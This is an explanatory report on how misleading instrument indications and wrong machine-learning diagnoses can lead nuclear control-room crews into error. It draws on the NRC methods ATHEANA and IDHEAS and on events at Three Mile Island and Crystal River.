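# Misleading indications and wrong machine advice in human reliability analysis: ATHEANA and IDHEAS

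## What is a misleading indication, and how do analysts count human error?

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the part of risk assessment that identifies how people can fail when running a technical system and estimates the probability of each failure. In nuclear power, much of it concerns control-room crews responding to accidents. Crews know the state of the plant mostly through its instruments. A misleading indication is a displayed value, status or alarm that differs from the true state of the plant, or one that is correct but points to a wrong conclusion. Operators who trust such an indication can confidently take a harmful action. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has developed two methods that address this problem: A Technique for Human Event Analysis (ATHEANA) and the Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS). Machine-learning software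 that suggests diagnoses can also mislead operators, though in a somewhat different way.

### The crew, the plant and the path of information

A typical US crew has a shift manager, a supervisor who reads the procedures and directs the response, two reactor operators at the controls and a technical adviser. Equipment operators in the plant report by radio or telephone. Written procedures govern most of what the crew does. An alarm has its own response sheet, a larger disturbance calls for an abnormal operating procedure, and after a reactor trip (an automatic shutdown) the crew turns to the emergency operating procedures. Since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, US plants have used symptom-based emergency procedures, in which the crew acts on readings such as pressure and water level without first identifying the accident. This helps a crew that cannot yet diagnose the event, but it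 also makes the response depend more on the readings. Abnormal procedures still require a diagnosis, because the crew has to pick the right one. In *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, Cho and Lee (2026) note that large plants have so many of these procedures that choosing among them under time pressure is hard.

A sensor turns a physical condition into a signal, electronics or software process the signal, and a display shows the result to the operators, who interpret it. NRC's *Technical Basis and Implementation Guidelines for A Technique for Human Event Analysis* (2000) distinguishes an operator's mental model, a general understanding of how the plant works, from the situation model, a picture of what the plant is doing now. NRC's *ATHEANA User's Guide* (2007) divides the human part of the process into four steps: monitoring and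 detection, situation assessment, response planning and response implementation. An error early in the process can pass uncorrected through all the later steps, so that the operators plan sensibly and act skilfully but respond to a state the plant is not in.

Later evidence often corrects a mistaken understanding of the situation, but the guide's glossary lists several habits of mind that work against correction. People give more weight to the data they see first than to later data, and they tend to read new data as signs of events they have met often or recently.

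Most of the examples that follow involve a pressurised-water reactor, which has two separate water circuits. Water in the primary circuit carries heat from the fuel to the steam generators, large heat exchangers where water in the second circuit boils into steam that drives the turbine. Feedwater pumps supply the steam generators, with auxiliary feedwater pumps as a backup. High pressure stops the primary water from boiling. The pressuriser, a tank of water and steam joined to the primary circuit, controls this pressure with electric heaters that raise it and water sprays that lower it. An NRC training manual gives the normal setting as 2,235 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure, or about 15.4 megapascals. If the pressure climbs too far, a relief valve at the top of the pressuriser opens, and it should close again afterwards. If it sticks open, the primary circuit leaks through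 it. Safety injection is the emergency system that pumps water into the primary circuit to replace what is being lost.

### Five kinds of wrong or misleading information

The NRC's 2000 guidelines sort instrument problems into "information wrong", which covers failed sensors and computers, and "information misleading", which covers displays. A finer division is more useful, because a check that exposes one kind of fault can miss another.

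The simplest case is a failed sensor. The NRC user's guide gives an example from aviation. Before an Air Florida Boeing 737 crashed into a Washington bridge in 1982, ice on a pressure probe had made the instruments show more thrust than the engines were producing. A second sensor measuring the same quantity will usually reveal such a fault, unless the same cause has disabled both.

A display can also show a commanded state instead of the actual one. Some valve lights take their signal from the solenoid or motor drive that moves the valve, so they show only that the command was sent or that the drive turned, but the crew reads them as the valve's position. If the stem has separated from the disk that blocks the flow, the drive moves and the disk stays where it was. The indicator is working as designed, and a second light on the same circuit would show the same thing. The crew needs other evidence,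 such as flow or temperature downstream of the valve.

A correct reading can also mislead. In normal operation the pressuriser is the only place in the primary circuit where water has a free surface, so operators use its level to judge how much water the whole circuit holds. If a relief valve at the top of the pressuriser sticks open, pressure falls, water elsewhere in the circuit begins to boil, and the steam pushes water up into the pressuriser. The pressuriser then fills while the circuit as a whole empties. This reading led the Three Mile Island crew to believe the system was full. *A Technique for Human Error Analysis (ATHEANA)*, by Cooper, Ramey-Smith and colleagues (1996), described the level indication in such a scenario as reading incorrectly. That is fair if the gauge is taken to show the water in the whole circuit, but the instrument may be measuring the pressuriser level accurately,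 in which case repairing or duplicating it would not help.

Many displayed values are calculated from other values, and a calculation can go wrong while every sensor works. For example, a common level gauge measures a pressure difference and converts it to a height. In the simplest arrangement the difference is p = ρgh, where ρ is the density of the water, g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the height of the column. The conversion uses an assumed density. Suppose this is 600 kilograms per cubic metre, roughly right for very hot water, and the water then cools until its density is 840. A column 2 metres high will now show as 2.8 metres. To catch the error, someone has to know what the calculation assumes. The NRC guidelines list this missing temperature correction among the instrument algorithms that can confuse operators, and warn more generally that the plant can behave in a way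 that makes an algorithm generate a wrong "story".

Unlike all of these, a recommendation such as "Enter the procedure for a steam generator tube leak" is a conclusion, not a measurement. Whoever or whatever produced it has already done part of the crew's interpreting. Correct displays are neither necessary nor sufficient for a recommendation to be correct. From here on, a wrong recommendation means a diagnosis or proposed action from a support system that would make the plant less safe if the crew followed it. It is plausible if it fits most of what the crew can see. The NRC's 2000 table of information problems has no entry for advice from a machine. Its nearest entry is wrong, misleading or ambiguous communication from people, such as field operators and maintenance technicians.

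### How a human failure enters a risk calculation

HRA supplies inputs to a larger calculation, the probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). A PRA begins with an initiating event, such as a broken pipe, and an estimate of how often it happens per year. An event tree then branches on whether each system or action needed in response works or fails. Fault trees show how each system could fail. As NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024) explains, analysts add up the probabilities of the sequences that lead to the same outcome and multiply the sum by the frequency of the initiating event. A Level 1 PRA estimates the frequency of reactor core damage. Level 2 extends the analysis to the release of radioactive material, and Level 3 to the consequences for the public.

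One path through an event tree might look like this:

small leak (0.02 per year) × crew wrongly stops safety injection (0.00075) = core damage (0.000015 per year)

The second and third numbers come from the first trial of ATHEANA, in which Cooper and colleagues reworked part of an existing PRA for the Surry plant in Virginia. The leak frequency follows from those two numbers if the product has no other factors. The result is one core-damage accident in about 67,000 years of operation from this path alone.

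The middle term is a human error probability (HEP), the share of such leaks in which the crew would fail, so it is not a rate per year. It is the probability of a human failure event (HFE), which is the loss of a plant function as the PRA models it, here the loss of high-pressure injection. An HFE results from at least one unsafe action, which is something a person does or neglects to do. In the Surry trial, the operators turned off running pumps because they mistakenly believed that the plant had met the procedure's conditions for stopping them. An HFE also includes the failure to correct the problem in time. If the crew notices and restarts the pumps before serious damage follows, analysts count a recovery.

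Turning off the pumps is an error of commission because the operators did something that made matters worse. An error of omission is a failure to do something necessary, such as starting auxiliary feedwater. Analysts can easily find candidate omissions by going through the steps that a procedure requires, since somebody might miss any of them. Commissions are harder to identify because operators could do countless wrong things, nearly all of which they would never consider. The analyst needs some reason to think that a trained crew would take a particular wrong action, and a misleading indication often provides one.

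### What ATHEANA and IDHEAS were meant to fix

Early PRAs mostly left out errors of commission. Cooper and colleagues recount that the Lewis Commission, which reviewed the first comprehensive nuclear PRA, listed among that PRA's flaws its omission of the possibility that operators might make an accident worse. Six months later the Three Mile Island crew shut off safety injection. Errors of commission continued despite better procedures, training and hardware, while PRAs still largely ignored them. In July 1995 an NRC office reported 14 events in 41 months in which someone had inappropriately bypassed or defeated an engineered safety feature, though wrong displays may not have played a part in all of them.

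Cooper and colleagues built ATHEANA in 1996 to close that gap. Its central idea is the error-forcing context, a combination of plant conditions and human factors that makes an unsafe action much more likely. In an invented example, crews wrongly stop injection in one of every 10,000 ordinary leaks, but in nine of every ten leaks that coincide with a certain instrument fault. If the fault accompanies one leak in 500, it contributes 0.0018 to the HEP, eighteen times the rate for ordinary leaks. An analyst who studies only ordinary leaks will miss nearly all of the risk. The 2000 guidelines, which changed "Error" in the method's name to "Event", described a full search for these contexts but not a complete way to calculate probabilities. The 2007 user's guide simplified the search and added a procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts.

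IDHEAS arose from a different complaint, that there were too many methods and their results disagreed. NRC's *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* (2021) puts the number developed worldwide at about 50. In November 2006 the Commission asked its advisory committee on reactor safeguards to work with NRC staff towards a single method, or at least towards guidance on which to use when. The staff compared existing methods with what crews did in simulators, then decided to build a new one. It was meant to fix four weaknesses in the existing methods: a narrow focus on procedure-led responses at full power, a thin basis in cognitive science, large differences between analysts' results, and a shortage of data.

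The work produced a series of reports. One, on the cognitive basis, appeared in 2016, and in 2017 the NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute, the industry's research body, published a version for events that begin at full power. IDHEAS-G, from 2021, is the general framework from which developers can derive methods for particular uses. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) presents the version for everyday regulatory work and replaces a 2020 edition. NRC staff can use it to judge the risk significance of plant events and inspection findings. A companion NRC report, IDHEAS-DATA, gathers human error data from the research literature. IDHEAS treats "information availability and reliability" as one of 20 performance-influencing factors, the conditions that raise or lower the chance of error. The NRC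 report still lists the older problem, how to treat errors of commission, among the areas that need more research.

### Advice from a machine

An operator support system is software that helps a crew interpret the plant's condition or choose a response. Conventional systems apply rules written by engineers, for example to rank alarms or check whether the conditions for entering a procedure are met. A machine-learning system is trained on examples, often simulator runs, to associate patterns in plant data with faults, so it can offer a diagnosis when a conventional display would show only the data.

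Cho and Lee's module, for example, gives the crew candidate diagnoses with a confidence level for each, the variables that contributed to them, and a comparison between current readings and the entry conditions of the matching procedure. It also shows how much time remains before a reactor trip and whether a faulty instrument might be distorting the symptoms. The operators still decide. Although Cho and Lee present the ranked candidates as an alternative to a single confirmed diagnosis, the screen opens with only one, named in a yellow panel. An operator has to select it to see the others, which a hurried crew might never do.

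Cho and Lee acknowledge that such models may behave unpredictably in scenarios unlike their training data, that faulty instruments can mislead them, and that simulator data do not quite match data from a real plant. The first two problems arise in conditions close to those that ATHEANA's developers found in serious accidents, where the plant was outside its expected range and the instruments were sometimes wrong. The paper describes the interface's design but does not test it on crews, so it does not show how operators would respond to a wrong diagnosis in the yellow panel.

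The first question is how well ATHEANA and IDHEAS identify situations in which wrong information leads a crew into error, and whether plant events and simulator studies support the probabilities these methods produce. The second is whether a plausible but wrong recommendation from a machine-learning system is the same hazard as a wrong display and can be analyzed with the same methods, or whether it needs a separate estimate.

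## What have operators done when their displays were wrong?

Operators have switched off safety systems that the plant needed and left them off while other instruments indicated a problem. Two events at American pressurised-water reactors built by Babcock & Wilcox show how this can happen. In both, a valve stuck open while its lights showed it closed. NRC's *Representations of Selected Operational Events from an ATHEANA Perspective*, an appendix to the 2000 guidelines, reconstructs both events from earlier investigations.

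### Three Mile Island 2, 1979

Just before 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979 the reactor was running at 97 per cent power. For about 11 hours operators had been trying to clear a blocked pipe in the system that purifies feedwater, using an air lance that they had wrongly connected to the instrument air supply. Moisture entered that supply and closed valves in the feedwater line. The turbine tripped, pressure in the primary circuit rose, the relief valve on the pressuriser opened and the reactor tripped. Emergency feedwater started automatically but could not reach the steam generators, because someone had left its block valves shut, probably during maintenance 42 hours earlier. Tags on the control panel hid the lights that showed the valves were shut. The crew found and opened the valves after eight minutes.

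The relief valve had stuck open, but its light showed only that it had been commanded to close. Pressure fell and high-pressure injection started automatically. But about five minutes into the event, the pressuriser level was 363 inches (9.2 metres) and rising towards the procedures' limit of 400. The operators cut injection almost to zero. They had come from the Navy's nuclear programme, where letting the pressuriser fill completely, or "going solid", is a major concern because the crew can then lose control of the pressure.

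EG&G, a contractor at the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory, later concluded that conditions in the surge line, the pipe between the pressuriser and the main circuit, had limited how much liquid could drain out of the pressuriser, and that this partly explained the misleading level. Experiments on a scaled model and computer calculations supported that explanation.

The crew had other evidence of a leak. The pipe downstream of the relief valve was hot, but the operators knew that the valve leaked and that the pipe often read high, so they dismissed the reading. They dismissed it twice more, attributing the heat to the valve's first opening. Between 04:14 and 04:20 a safety disk burst on the tank that collects the valve's discharge. The operators noticed the tank's pressure drop but did not connect it with an open valve. At 04:38 they learned that pumps were running in the sump of the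 containment building, a sign that water was collecting there, and turned the pumps off. At 05:14 and 05:41 they shut down the main coolant pumps, which were vibrating badly because steam had mixed with the water. When thermocouples at the top of the core gave very high readings, the crew thought the instruments were faulty.

At 06:18 the operators asked for another reading of the pipe temperature, and four minutes later they closed the block valve, a second valve in the same line. The leak had lasted about two hours and 20 minutes. NRC gives most of the credit for the eventual recovery to outsiders, who worked out the right response. At 07:13 the crew reopened the block valve, saw the pipe temperature rise, and closed it again. They did not restore injection until 07:20, when they started it by hand. The water fell to about three feet (0.9 metres) above the bottom of the fuel, and fuel temperatures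 passed 2,500 °F (1,370 °C).

A crew at another plant, Davis-Besse, had already made much the same mistake in September 1977. According to the October 1979 report of the President's Commission on the accident, a relief valve stuck open there too, and pressure fell while the pressuriser level rose. The operators interfered with injection, apparently because they relied on the level. The reactor was at only 9 per cent power, someone closed the block valve after about 20 minutes, and there were no serious consequences. The Commission counted this among several warnings that the manufacturer and the NRC had disregarded.

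### Crystal River 3, 1991

At 02:49 on 8 December 1991, the crew at Crystal River 3 in Florida were restarting the reactor after a short maintenance outage. A small power increase raised the pressure slightly, and the control system opened the pressuriser's spray valve to lower it. The valve's actuator then failed, leaving the valve partly open while its lights showed it closed. The control room had no instrument for flow in the spray line. *Human Performance Study Report Crystal River Unit 3* (Rosenthal, 1992) describes the result as a slow loss of pressure. The reactor tripped at 03:09, so the crew had 20 minutes to look for the cause.

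They quickly concluded that the primary water was cooling and therefore shrinking. To heat it, an operator raised reactor power three times between 02:51 and 03:00. Workers in the plant reported steam flowing to the deaerator, a tank that removes gas from feedwater, which seemed to explain the cooling. The crew shut off that steam, but the pressure kept falling. They still did not reconsider, even though the pressuriser level stayed fairly stable, when shrinking water should have lowered it too, and the average water temperature barely changed.

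At about 02:53, the operators used the spray valve's control to make sure it was closed, although the lights already showed it closed. The command went to the failed actuator, so the valve stayed open while the lights continued to show it closed. The check could therefore only reassure them. They had, however, been told about trouble with that indicator in the briefing at the start of their shift.

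At 03:11, with the pressure at 1,640 pounds per square inch, an alarm signalled that the automatic start of safety injection was not bypassed. An operator bypassed the automatic start on both trains. The operator had not asked a supervisor and did not know why the pressure was falling, but expected the crew to stop the fall soon. When a colleague questioned the decision, a supervisor had the bypass removed, and injection started immediately. The bypass lasted six minutes according to NRC's summary of the event, or eight according to the times in its log.

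Injection raised the pressure, and the crew began to worry about overfilling the pressuriser. At 03:21 they cut off the flow. They were following the correct procedure by this point, but they stopped reading once they had met its conditions for ending injection, so they did not reach the instruction to close the isolation valve in the spray line. The pressure fell again, and at 03:42 they resumed a controlled flow. At 03:53 a supervisor suggested that closing the isolation valve might help. Within about a minute the pressure was rising rapidly. The wrong indication had misled the crew for just over an hour. NRC inspectors later listed four apparent violations.

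### Reasonable actions, wrong beliefs

The crews at Three Mile Island and Crystal River were each trying to protect the plant, based on the condition they believed it was in. Cutting injection at Three Mile Island would have been sensible if the circuit had really been full, and the crew's background and the written limit on level both supported doing so. Raising power at Crystal River would have been a reasonable response if the water had been cooling too fast.

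The bypass at Crystal River fits the pattern less well. Plant policy did not allow it while the cause was unknown, and the crew could have believed the same theory without bypassing the automatic signal. The false lights help explain why the crew misread the event, but not everything they did in response. NRC also points to the crew's limited experience with unplanned events, supervisors who gave little early guidance, unclear procedures, and the time of night. An analyst who models only the failed indicator would leave out much of what made the bypass likely.

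At Three Mile Island, the operators knew that the relief valve leaked, which gave them a reason to dismiss a true warning. At Crystal River, the operators had heard that the indicator was unreliable, which should have made them doubt a false warning, but they did not use the information. Crews who are told that an instrument is suspect also need to know what the fault would look like and which independent reading could show whether the instrument is wrong.

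In both cases, someone from outside the original crew helped end the error, and the decisive step was closing a second valve in the same line. Nobody had to prove that the first valve's light was wrong before doing this. Closing the second valve was also a much better test than repeating the command to the first, because the second valve did not share the failed part.

### When digital equipment degrades

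The misleading indications in these events came from simple lights. In a newer control room, a lot of software may sit between a sensor and the operator. NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions*, published in December 2025, examines what happens when such digital systems work badly or fail. A first version appeared in 2010, and the NRC added the resulting guidance to its design review guidelines in 2020.

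NRC divides the equipment into sensors, monitoring software that evaluates their signals, automation and control, and communications, and a problem in any of these can mislead a crew. At St. Lucie 2 in June 2006, a software error made the calculated feedwater flow slightly too low. The system used that flow to calculate reactor power, so the displayed power was also too low, and an operator raised the actual power above the licensed limit. At the Perry plant in 2007, the status light on a weakened power supply for the feedwater controls showed normal operation. When a second supply failed, the feedwater pumps tripped and the reactor shut down. At Browns Ferry 3 in 2006, heavy traffic on the plant's network disabled the speed controls of two large pumps, and no display showed the operators that the network was overloaded.

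A screen can also freeze at a normal-looking value. In one event a digital alarm system locked up, and more than an hour passed before an operator noticed that an alarm had reached a printer but not the main panel. When a display is delayed, an operator who raises a pump's speed and sees no change may raise it again, and then both commands take effect. At a chemical plant, an overloaded computer stopped updating its screens, and operators drove valves fully open or shut while they waited for a response. The event ended in an emergency shutdown.

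Calculated values are especially awkward because one bad sensor can produce several readings that agree with each other. Suppose a tank has a floor area of 2 square metres, and 0.10 cubic metres of water flows in and out each minute. The true level is constant. The plant measures the level and the outflow, and the software works out the inflow:

inflow = outflow + floor area × rate of rise in level

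If the level gauge now drifts upwards by 1 centimetre a minute, the screen will show an inflow of 0.10 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.12 cubic metres a minute. The operator sees a rising level and an inflow large enough to cause it, so the two readings are consistent with each other but both wrong. A separate flow meter on the inlet would still read 0.10 and reveal the fault.

Reising and Sanderson, whose work NRC reviews, tested this idea with 44 college students who ran a simulated pasteurising plant. Half had a graphical display designed to highlight relationships between readings, and half had a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments. The graphical display led to the best diagnoses when sensors measured every quantity directly, and the worst when the software had to infer some of them. In every condition except the best one, the students diagnosed fewer than half of the faults correctly. Results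 from students running a simplified process are weak evidence about licensed operators, but the reversal matters for design because a display that makes relationships easy to see will also make false relationships look convincing.

NRC also traced 22 possible faults in one controller of a real plant's digital feedwater system through to the operators' displays. Five would end automatic control of the main feedwater valve. The displays would give some information about each, but no alarm, so the crew might be slow to take over. The other 17 would leave automatic control working, and eight of those would produce no indication at all. One fault would make the steam generator level read zero on a display, although the controller did not use that signal. An operator who believed the display might add water until the real level tripped the reactor. The analysts thought this unlikely, because other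 readings would contradict the zero. They counted kinds of fault, not how often each occurs, so the share of actual failures that would go unseen could differ from eight in 22.

Under the review guidance, designers should make such faults visible. A failed instrument should produce a distinct change on the display, and the system should check data in real time where it can and mark each value as valid, invalid or unvalidated. Operators should be able to see individual sensor readings and tell whether a value was entered by a user, measured directly, derived from other measurements or computed as a higher-level summary. The design should also include backup systems and alarms for subsystem failures. During design, applicants should trace how equipment failures would appear on the display, identify those that resemble a real plant disturbance, train operators on them and include them in validation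 tests.

Designers also have to ask whether operators might mistake a real plant failure for an instrument fault, as the Three Mile Island crew did with the core thermocouples. This question is useful because a crew trained only to distrust displays could make that error more often. The measures have gaps. A range check will catch a level reading that drops to zero but not one that drifts within its normal range. A light that shows a command doesn't fit neatly into any of the four sources of information. NRC reviewers may also accept a design that departs from the criteria, and they apply the advice on the design process case by case.

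The evidence behind the guidance is limited in places. NRC acknowledges that most of the experiments used students and simple systems, with the exception of one simulator study of two professional crews, and that there is little operating experience on how digital faults affect operators. Its plant examples include Crystal River 3, as well as Dresden 2 and Fort Calhoun, where relief valve position indications were also wrong.

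### What event reports cannot show

People write event reports after they know how the event ended. The log for Three Mile Island lists a short series of clues, nearly all of which point to a leak. According to a note beneath it, a large number of alarms and indications occurred throughout, and the operators took many actions that the log omits. The crew had to pick the clues out from everything else as they arrived. The President's Commission was right that human errors made the accident "much worse", but that does not show how obvious the correct diagnosis was at 04:20.

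Retelling an event can also add interpretation and change basic facts. The Crystal River account condenses Meyer's (1992) *Trip Report*, written after a three-person team had analysed the event on site. A phrase such as "confirmation bias" in the later version is an analyst's interpretation of what the crew did, not an observation. NRC's summary of Three Mile Island gives 08:17 as the time of the crew's first attempt to restore injection, almost an hour later than the time in its own log.

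Investigators also choose which events to study. NRC's *Preliminary Special Study Report on Human Performance in Operating Events* (1992) drew general conclusions from 17 on-site investigations. NRC estimated that these covered between a quarter and a third of the events that had significantly challenged crews over two and a half years, which implies a total of roughly 51 to 68. That total excludes cases where a display was wrong but caused no significant challenge.

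Nobody has counted how often crews caught a wrong display, and this is the most serious gap for anyone who wants to estimate a probability. An operator who sees two gauges disagree, trusts the right one and calls a technician may leave no record except a repair order. Suppose there are three event reports in which some type of instrument fault misled the crew. Those reports would be the same whether crews caught the fault seven other times, so that it misled them in 30 per cent of cases, or 2,997 other times, so that it misled them in 0.1 per cent.

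Better record-keeping can help with part of this. Boring, Gertman and colleagues described a repository, built for the NRC, that collects human performance data from plants and experiments in a form reliability analysts can use. It makes events easier to compare, but it cannot include successful catches that nobody recorded. Analysts can therefore use event reports to learn which combinations of faults and beliefs have misled real crews, but they need other evidence to estimate the chance that the next crew will be misled.

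## How does ATHEANA search for conditions that lead operators into error?

Analysts use ATHEANA to look in advance for combinations of faults and beliefs that could mislead a crew. The method is based on the premise, drawn from NRC's study of serious events, that operators seldom fail at random. Unusual plant conditions combine with weaknesses in training, procedures or displays to trigger an "error mechanism", a usually helpful habit of thought. One such habit is matching a new event to the most similar familiar one, which lets an experienced operator deal quickly with a routine fault but misleads them when the event differs slightly from the routine.

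An analyst who accepts this premise has to look beyond the accident as the PRA defines it. PRA modellers often assume the version that places the greatest demand on equipment, such as the one that needs the most pumps in the shortest time. Another version may be harder for the crew, for instance if symptoms appear so slowly that operators begin to doubt whether the expected response is right.

### A definition that became weaker

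NRC's definitions of an error-forcing context differ in how likely the conditions must make error. The summary of its guidelines from 2000 defines the term as a combination of conditions that makes error "very likely". The main text uses only "likely", though it also describes contexts that virtually force operators to fail. NRC's 2007 user's guide requires only that unsafe actions be "more likely".

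An error can become much more likely and still be uncommon. Suppose crews wrongly stop safety injection in one of every 1,000 ordinary leaks, but in one of every 20 leaks that coincide with a certain instrument fault. The fault makes the error 50 times more likely, so it easily meets the 2007 definition. But 19 crews in 20 still respond correctly, so it would be odd to say that the fault makes error very likely, let alone that it forces anyone into it.

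The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1999), which advises NRC, called the term "error-forcing context" inconsistent and sometimes misleading in *NUREG-1624, Revision 1, "Technical Basis and Implementation Guidelines"*, a letter about a draft of the 2000 guidelines. The committee pointed out that the draft defined such a context as one in which error is likely, but later allowed for a context "so noncompelling that there is no increased likelihood" of an unsafe action. It asked NRC to find another name. NRC published the final version five months later and kept both the term and the passage.

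The committee was right about the inconsistency, because a context that does not raise the chance of error does not meet even the weaker 2007 definition. That definition does suit intermediate cases better, and NRC expected many or most contexts to be intermediate. But the term "error-forcing context" still suggests that the context compels error, so it is best not taken literally.

### The expected accident and its weak points

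The 2000 version of ATHEANA has ten steps. A specialist in human reliability leads a team that includes people who know the PRA, the plant's operation and its training programme. The team defines the question and the scope in the first two steps, and estimates probabilities and adds the result to the PRA in the last two. The search for error-forcing contexts comes between these steps.

The following simplified example applies ATHEANA's general tables to a small break in the pressuriser's steam space, the part above the water. NRC's own worked cases include such a break, but this example does not summarise NRC's analysis.

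In Step 3 the team describes the base case, which is the course the accident is normally expected to take. Operators and trainers explain what they would expect to see and do, and engineering calculations give the pressures, levels and temperatures over time. Ideally the description also records the plant's starting condition and the operators' main actions. For example, in an ordinary small leak, pressure and pressuriser level fall, safety injection starts automatically, and the crew keeps it running for as long as the plant needs it.

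In Step 4 the team decides which human failures would matter. NRC's tables list ways to defeat a safety function, such as switching off a pump, blocking its automatic start, diverting its water or running it outside its design limits. In the example, the failure is the loss of high-pressure injection, and the unsafe action is stopping or throttling the pumps while the reactor still needs their water.

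In Step 5, analysts look for weak points in what operators know and expect. Operators tend to read new data as signs of familiar events, so frequent training carries a risk. A well-practised response can become routine and no longer fit a variant of the accident. In rare events, the crew may have little training or guidance that applies. NRC considers failures of support systems, such as cooling water or compressed air, especially troublesome because their causes and effects are often unclear.

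The team also works out how operators tend to respond to particular readings. According to the NRC's table for pressurised-water reactors, they tend to reduce injection when the pressuriser level is high or rising, and to increase it when pressure is low or falling. In an ordinary leak, level and pressure fall together, so both tendencies favour injection. In a steam-space leak, the level rises while the pressure falls, so the tendencies conflict. A crew that gives priority to the level will be inclined to stop the injection pumps.

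Informal rules, which operators pick up from training, experience and colleagues, can strengthen that inclination. One of NRC's examples is "Don't go solid in pressurizer"; the Three Mile Island crew cut injection because of that worry. Another, which NRC classes as old practice, links safety injection to a low pressuriser level. An operator who remembers this rule may take a high level as a sign that the plant does not need injection.

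Several other rules concern the instruments. Operators learn in training to "Believe your indications" and to regard instruments as very reliable. They learn from plant folklore that readings correspond directly to the state of the plant and that indications are independent of one another. They also learn from experience that some indications always read false. Each of these rules may work well on most days. The Three Mile Island crew misapplied the rules for both trusting and discounting instruments when they trusted the misleading valve light and dismissed the hot discharge pipe, which was a real warning.

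Finally, the team draws the relevant emergency procedures as a flowchart. The team marks the points where a crew has to choose a branch, stop equipment or reconfigure a system, and notes how ambiguous each choice is and what would happen if the crew made a mistake.

### Departures from the expected accident

According to the NRC, no serious accident has followed its base case, the expected course of events. In Step 6, the team therefore uses four overlapping searches to find deviation scenarios, which are plausible departures from the base case that could mislead the crew.

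One search uses guide words from hazard and operability studies, which chemical engineers use to think of ways a process could depart from its design. The team applies each word to the initiating event or to the whole scenario. The table lists NRC's guide words with invented examples for a small leak.

| Guide word | Kind of departure | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| No or not | The base case does not hold | Signs of a leak appear, but there is no leak |
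| More, less | A quantity is larger or smaller | The hole is bigger or smaller than expected |
| Late, never, early | The timing changes | Injection starts late |
| Too quick, too slow | The speed changes | Pressure falls so slowly that nobody reacts |
| Too short, too long | The duration changes | The leak stops before the crew can find it |
| As well as, inadvertent | Something extra happens | The steam generators also lose feedwater |
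| Part of | Only some of the expected things happen | One of two injection pumps starts |
| Reversed | The opposite happens | Pressuriser level rises instead of falling |
| Repeated | Something recurs | A relief valve closes and then reopens |

The words overlap. For a large break, "more", "early", "quick" and "short" can all describe the same change. The overlap does no harm because the words are only meant to prompt ideas.

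"Reversed" leads the team directly to the steam-space leak. The team then checks whether a crew could follow the procedures exactly during that leak and still cause harm. Suppose a procedure allowed the crew to stop injection once the pressuriser level was high enough. That test might be reasonable for an ordinary leak, but it would be wrong for this one. The procedure would be much safer if it also required the water to be well below its boiling point. The remaining danger would be that a crew acted on the level without making the second check.

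The team also considers whether one person's slip could cause the deviation. NRC expects that the rest of the crew will usually catch a simple misreading. The exceptions are fast or confusing events, crews whose communication has broken down, and cases such as Crystal River, where everyone accepted the same mistaken diagnosis.

In another search, the team examines decision points in the procedures and informal rules for plant conditions that would lead the crew to take the wrong branch or make a familiar rule inappropriate. NRC notes that Julius, Jorgenson and colleagues had developed a similar method, but looked for instrument errors that could have this effect.

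Analysts can search support systems for single faults that might look like several. A loss of compressed air, for example, could trip the reactor and disable equipment that the crew needs afterwards. In the steam-space example, an analyst might look for an electrical fault that could open a relief valve and disable a useful display on the same power supply. PRA modellers often include complete losses of support systems, but they concentrate on the equipment and tend to leave out the confusion that a partial loss can cause.

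In the remaining search, the team works backwards from an unsafe action to the conditions that would prompt it. For example, operators tend to reduce injection when the pressuriser level is high, so the team looks for ways the level could rise while the reactor is losing water. This leads again to the steam-space leak. The NRC expects such repetition and treats the backward search as a way to catch anything the other searches missed.

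The team then combines its findings into a coherent scenario. NRC warns against adding so many conditions that the scenario becomes too rare to matter. Suppose a deviation occurs in 1 per cent of leaks and misleads half the crews that meet it. Its contribution to the risk is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. A further condition, present in a tenth of those cases, might raise the share of misled crews to 90 per cent. The narrower scenario is more convincing, but it contributes only 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0009, less than a fifth as much.

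### Where wrong indications enter the search

In the 2000 guidelines, NRC reserves Step 6 for physical deviations, meaning real changes in how the plant behaves. Step 7 covers cases where the crew's perception differs from the plant's behaviour because of a failed indicator or a misreading. In this step, the team adds complicating factors to the existing scenario. These include indicator failures, further equipment faults, and human factors such as a heavy workload or an inconvenient panel layout. The team need not add an indicator failure if the physical deviation is misleading enough by itself, but a false reading might turn a weaker deviation into an error-forcing context.

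An analyst can find the steam-space leak in Step 6 because it needs no instrument failure; the level gauge can be accurate. The false valve lights at Crystal River would come in at Step 7, as an addition to a real loss of pressure. St. Lucie 2 is harder to place because the plant was behaving normally when a software error made the displayed reactor power too low, so a search for physical deviations would have found nothing. That event was outside ATHEANA's usual scope, which is the response after an accident has begun, but a similar fault could occur during an accident. Wrong advice from a machine raises the same difficulty, because it can change what the crew believes while the plant behaves as its designers expected.

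The division is not strict. Some tables that analysts consult in Step 6 already contain questions about false indications, and NRC encourages the team to note complicating factors whenever they come to mind. The 2007 user's guide has nine steps, and none is devoted to complicating factors.

An NRC table describes scenarios that make it hard to understand the plant's condition correctly. In a "garden path" problem, strong but incorrect evidence makes the event look simple at first, and the correct symptoms appear only after the crew has begun to act. Misleading information includes out-of-date reports, distorted second-hand accounts, the limits of predictions and deliberate deception. Masking occurs when the actions of other people or automatic systems hide an important sign or seem to explain it. The steam flowing to the deaerator had this effect at Crystal River.

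For each kind of scenario, NRC lists error mechanisms, possible mistakes and conditions that could contribute. Misleading information may lead operators to the wrong step of a procedure, look like a familiar event that isn't the one occurring, or draw attention away from redundant instruments. NRC gives exactly the same entries for missing information. They ought to differ, because a blank display gives an operator a reason to look elsewhere that a plausible wrong value does not.

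Another set of tables deals with false indications more directly, at each stage of the crew's thinking:

- **Detection:** True and false readings may together look normal, or fit some work already under way, so the crew overlooks an important change.
- **Situation assessment:** The readings may match the wrong event, and the crew may stop considering other evidence.
- **Response planning:** A false reading may persuade the crew that a necessary action is no longer needed or is impossible. The crew may also lose time looking for a single explanation that fits every reading, including the false one.

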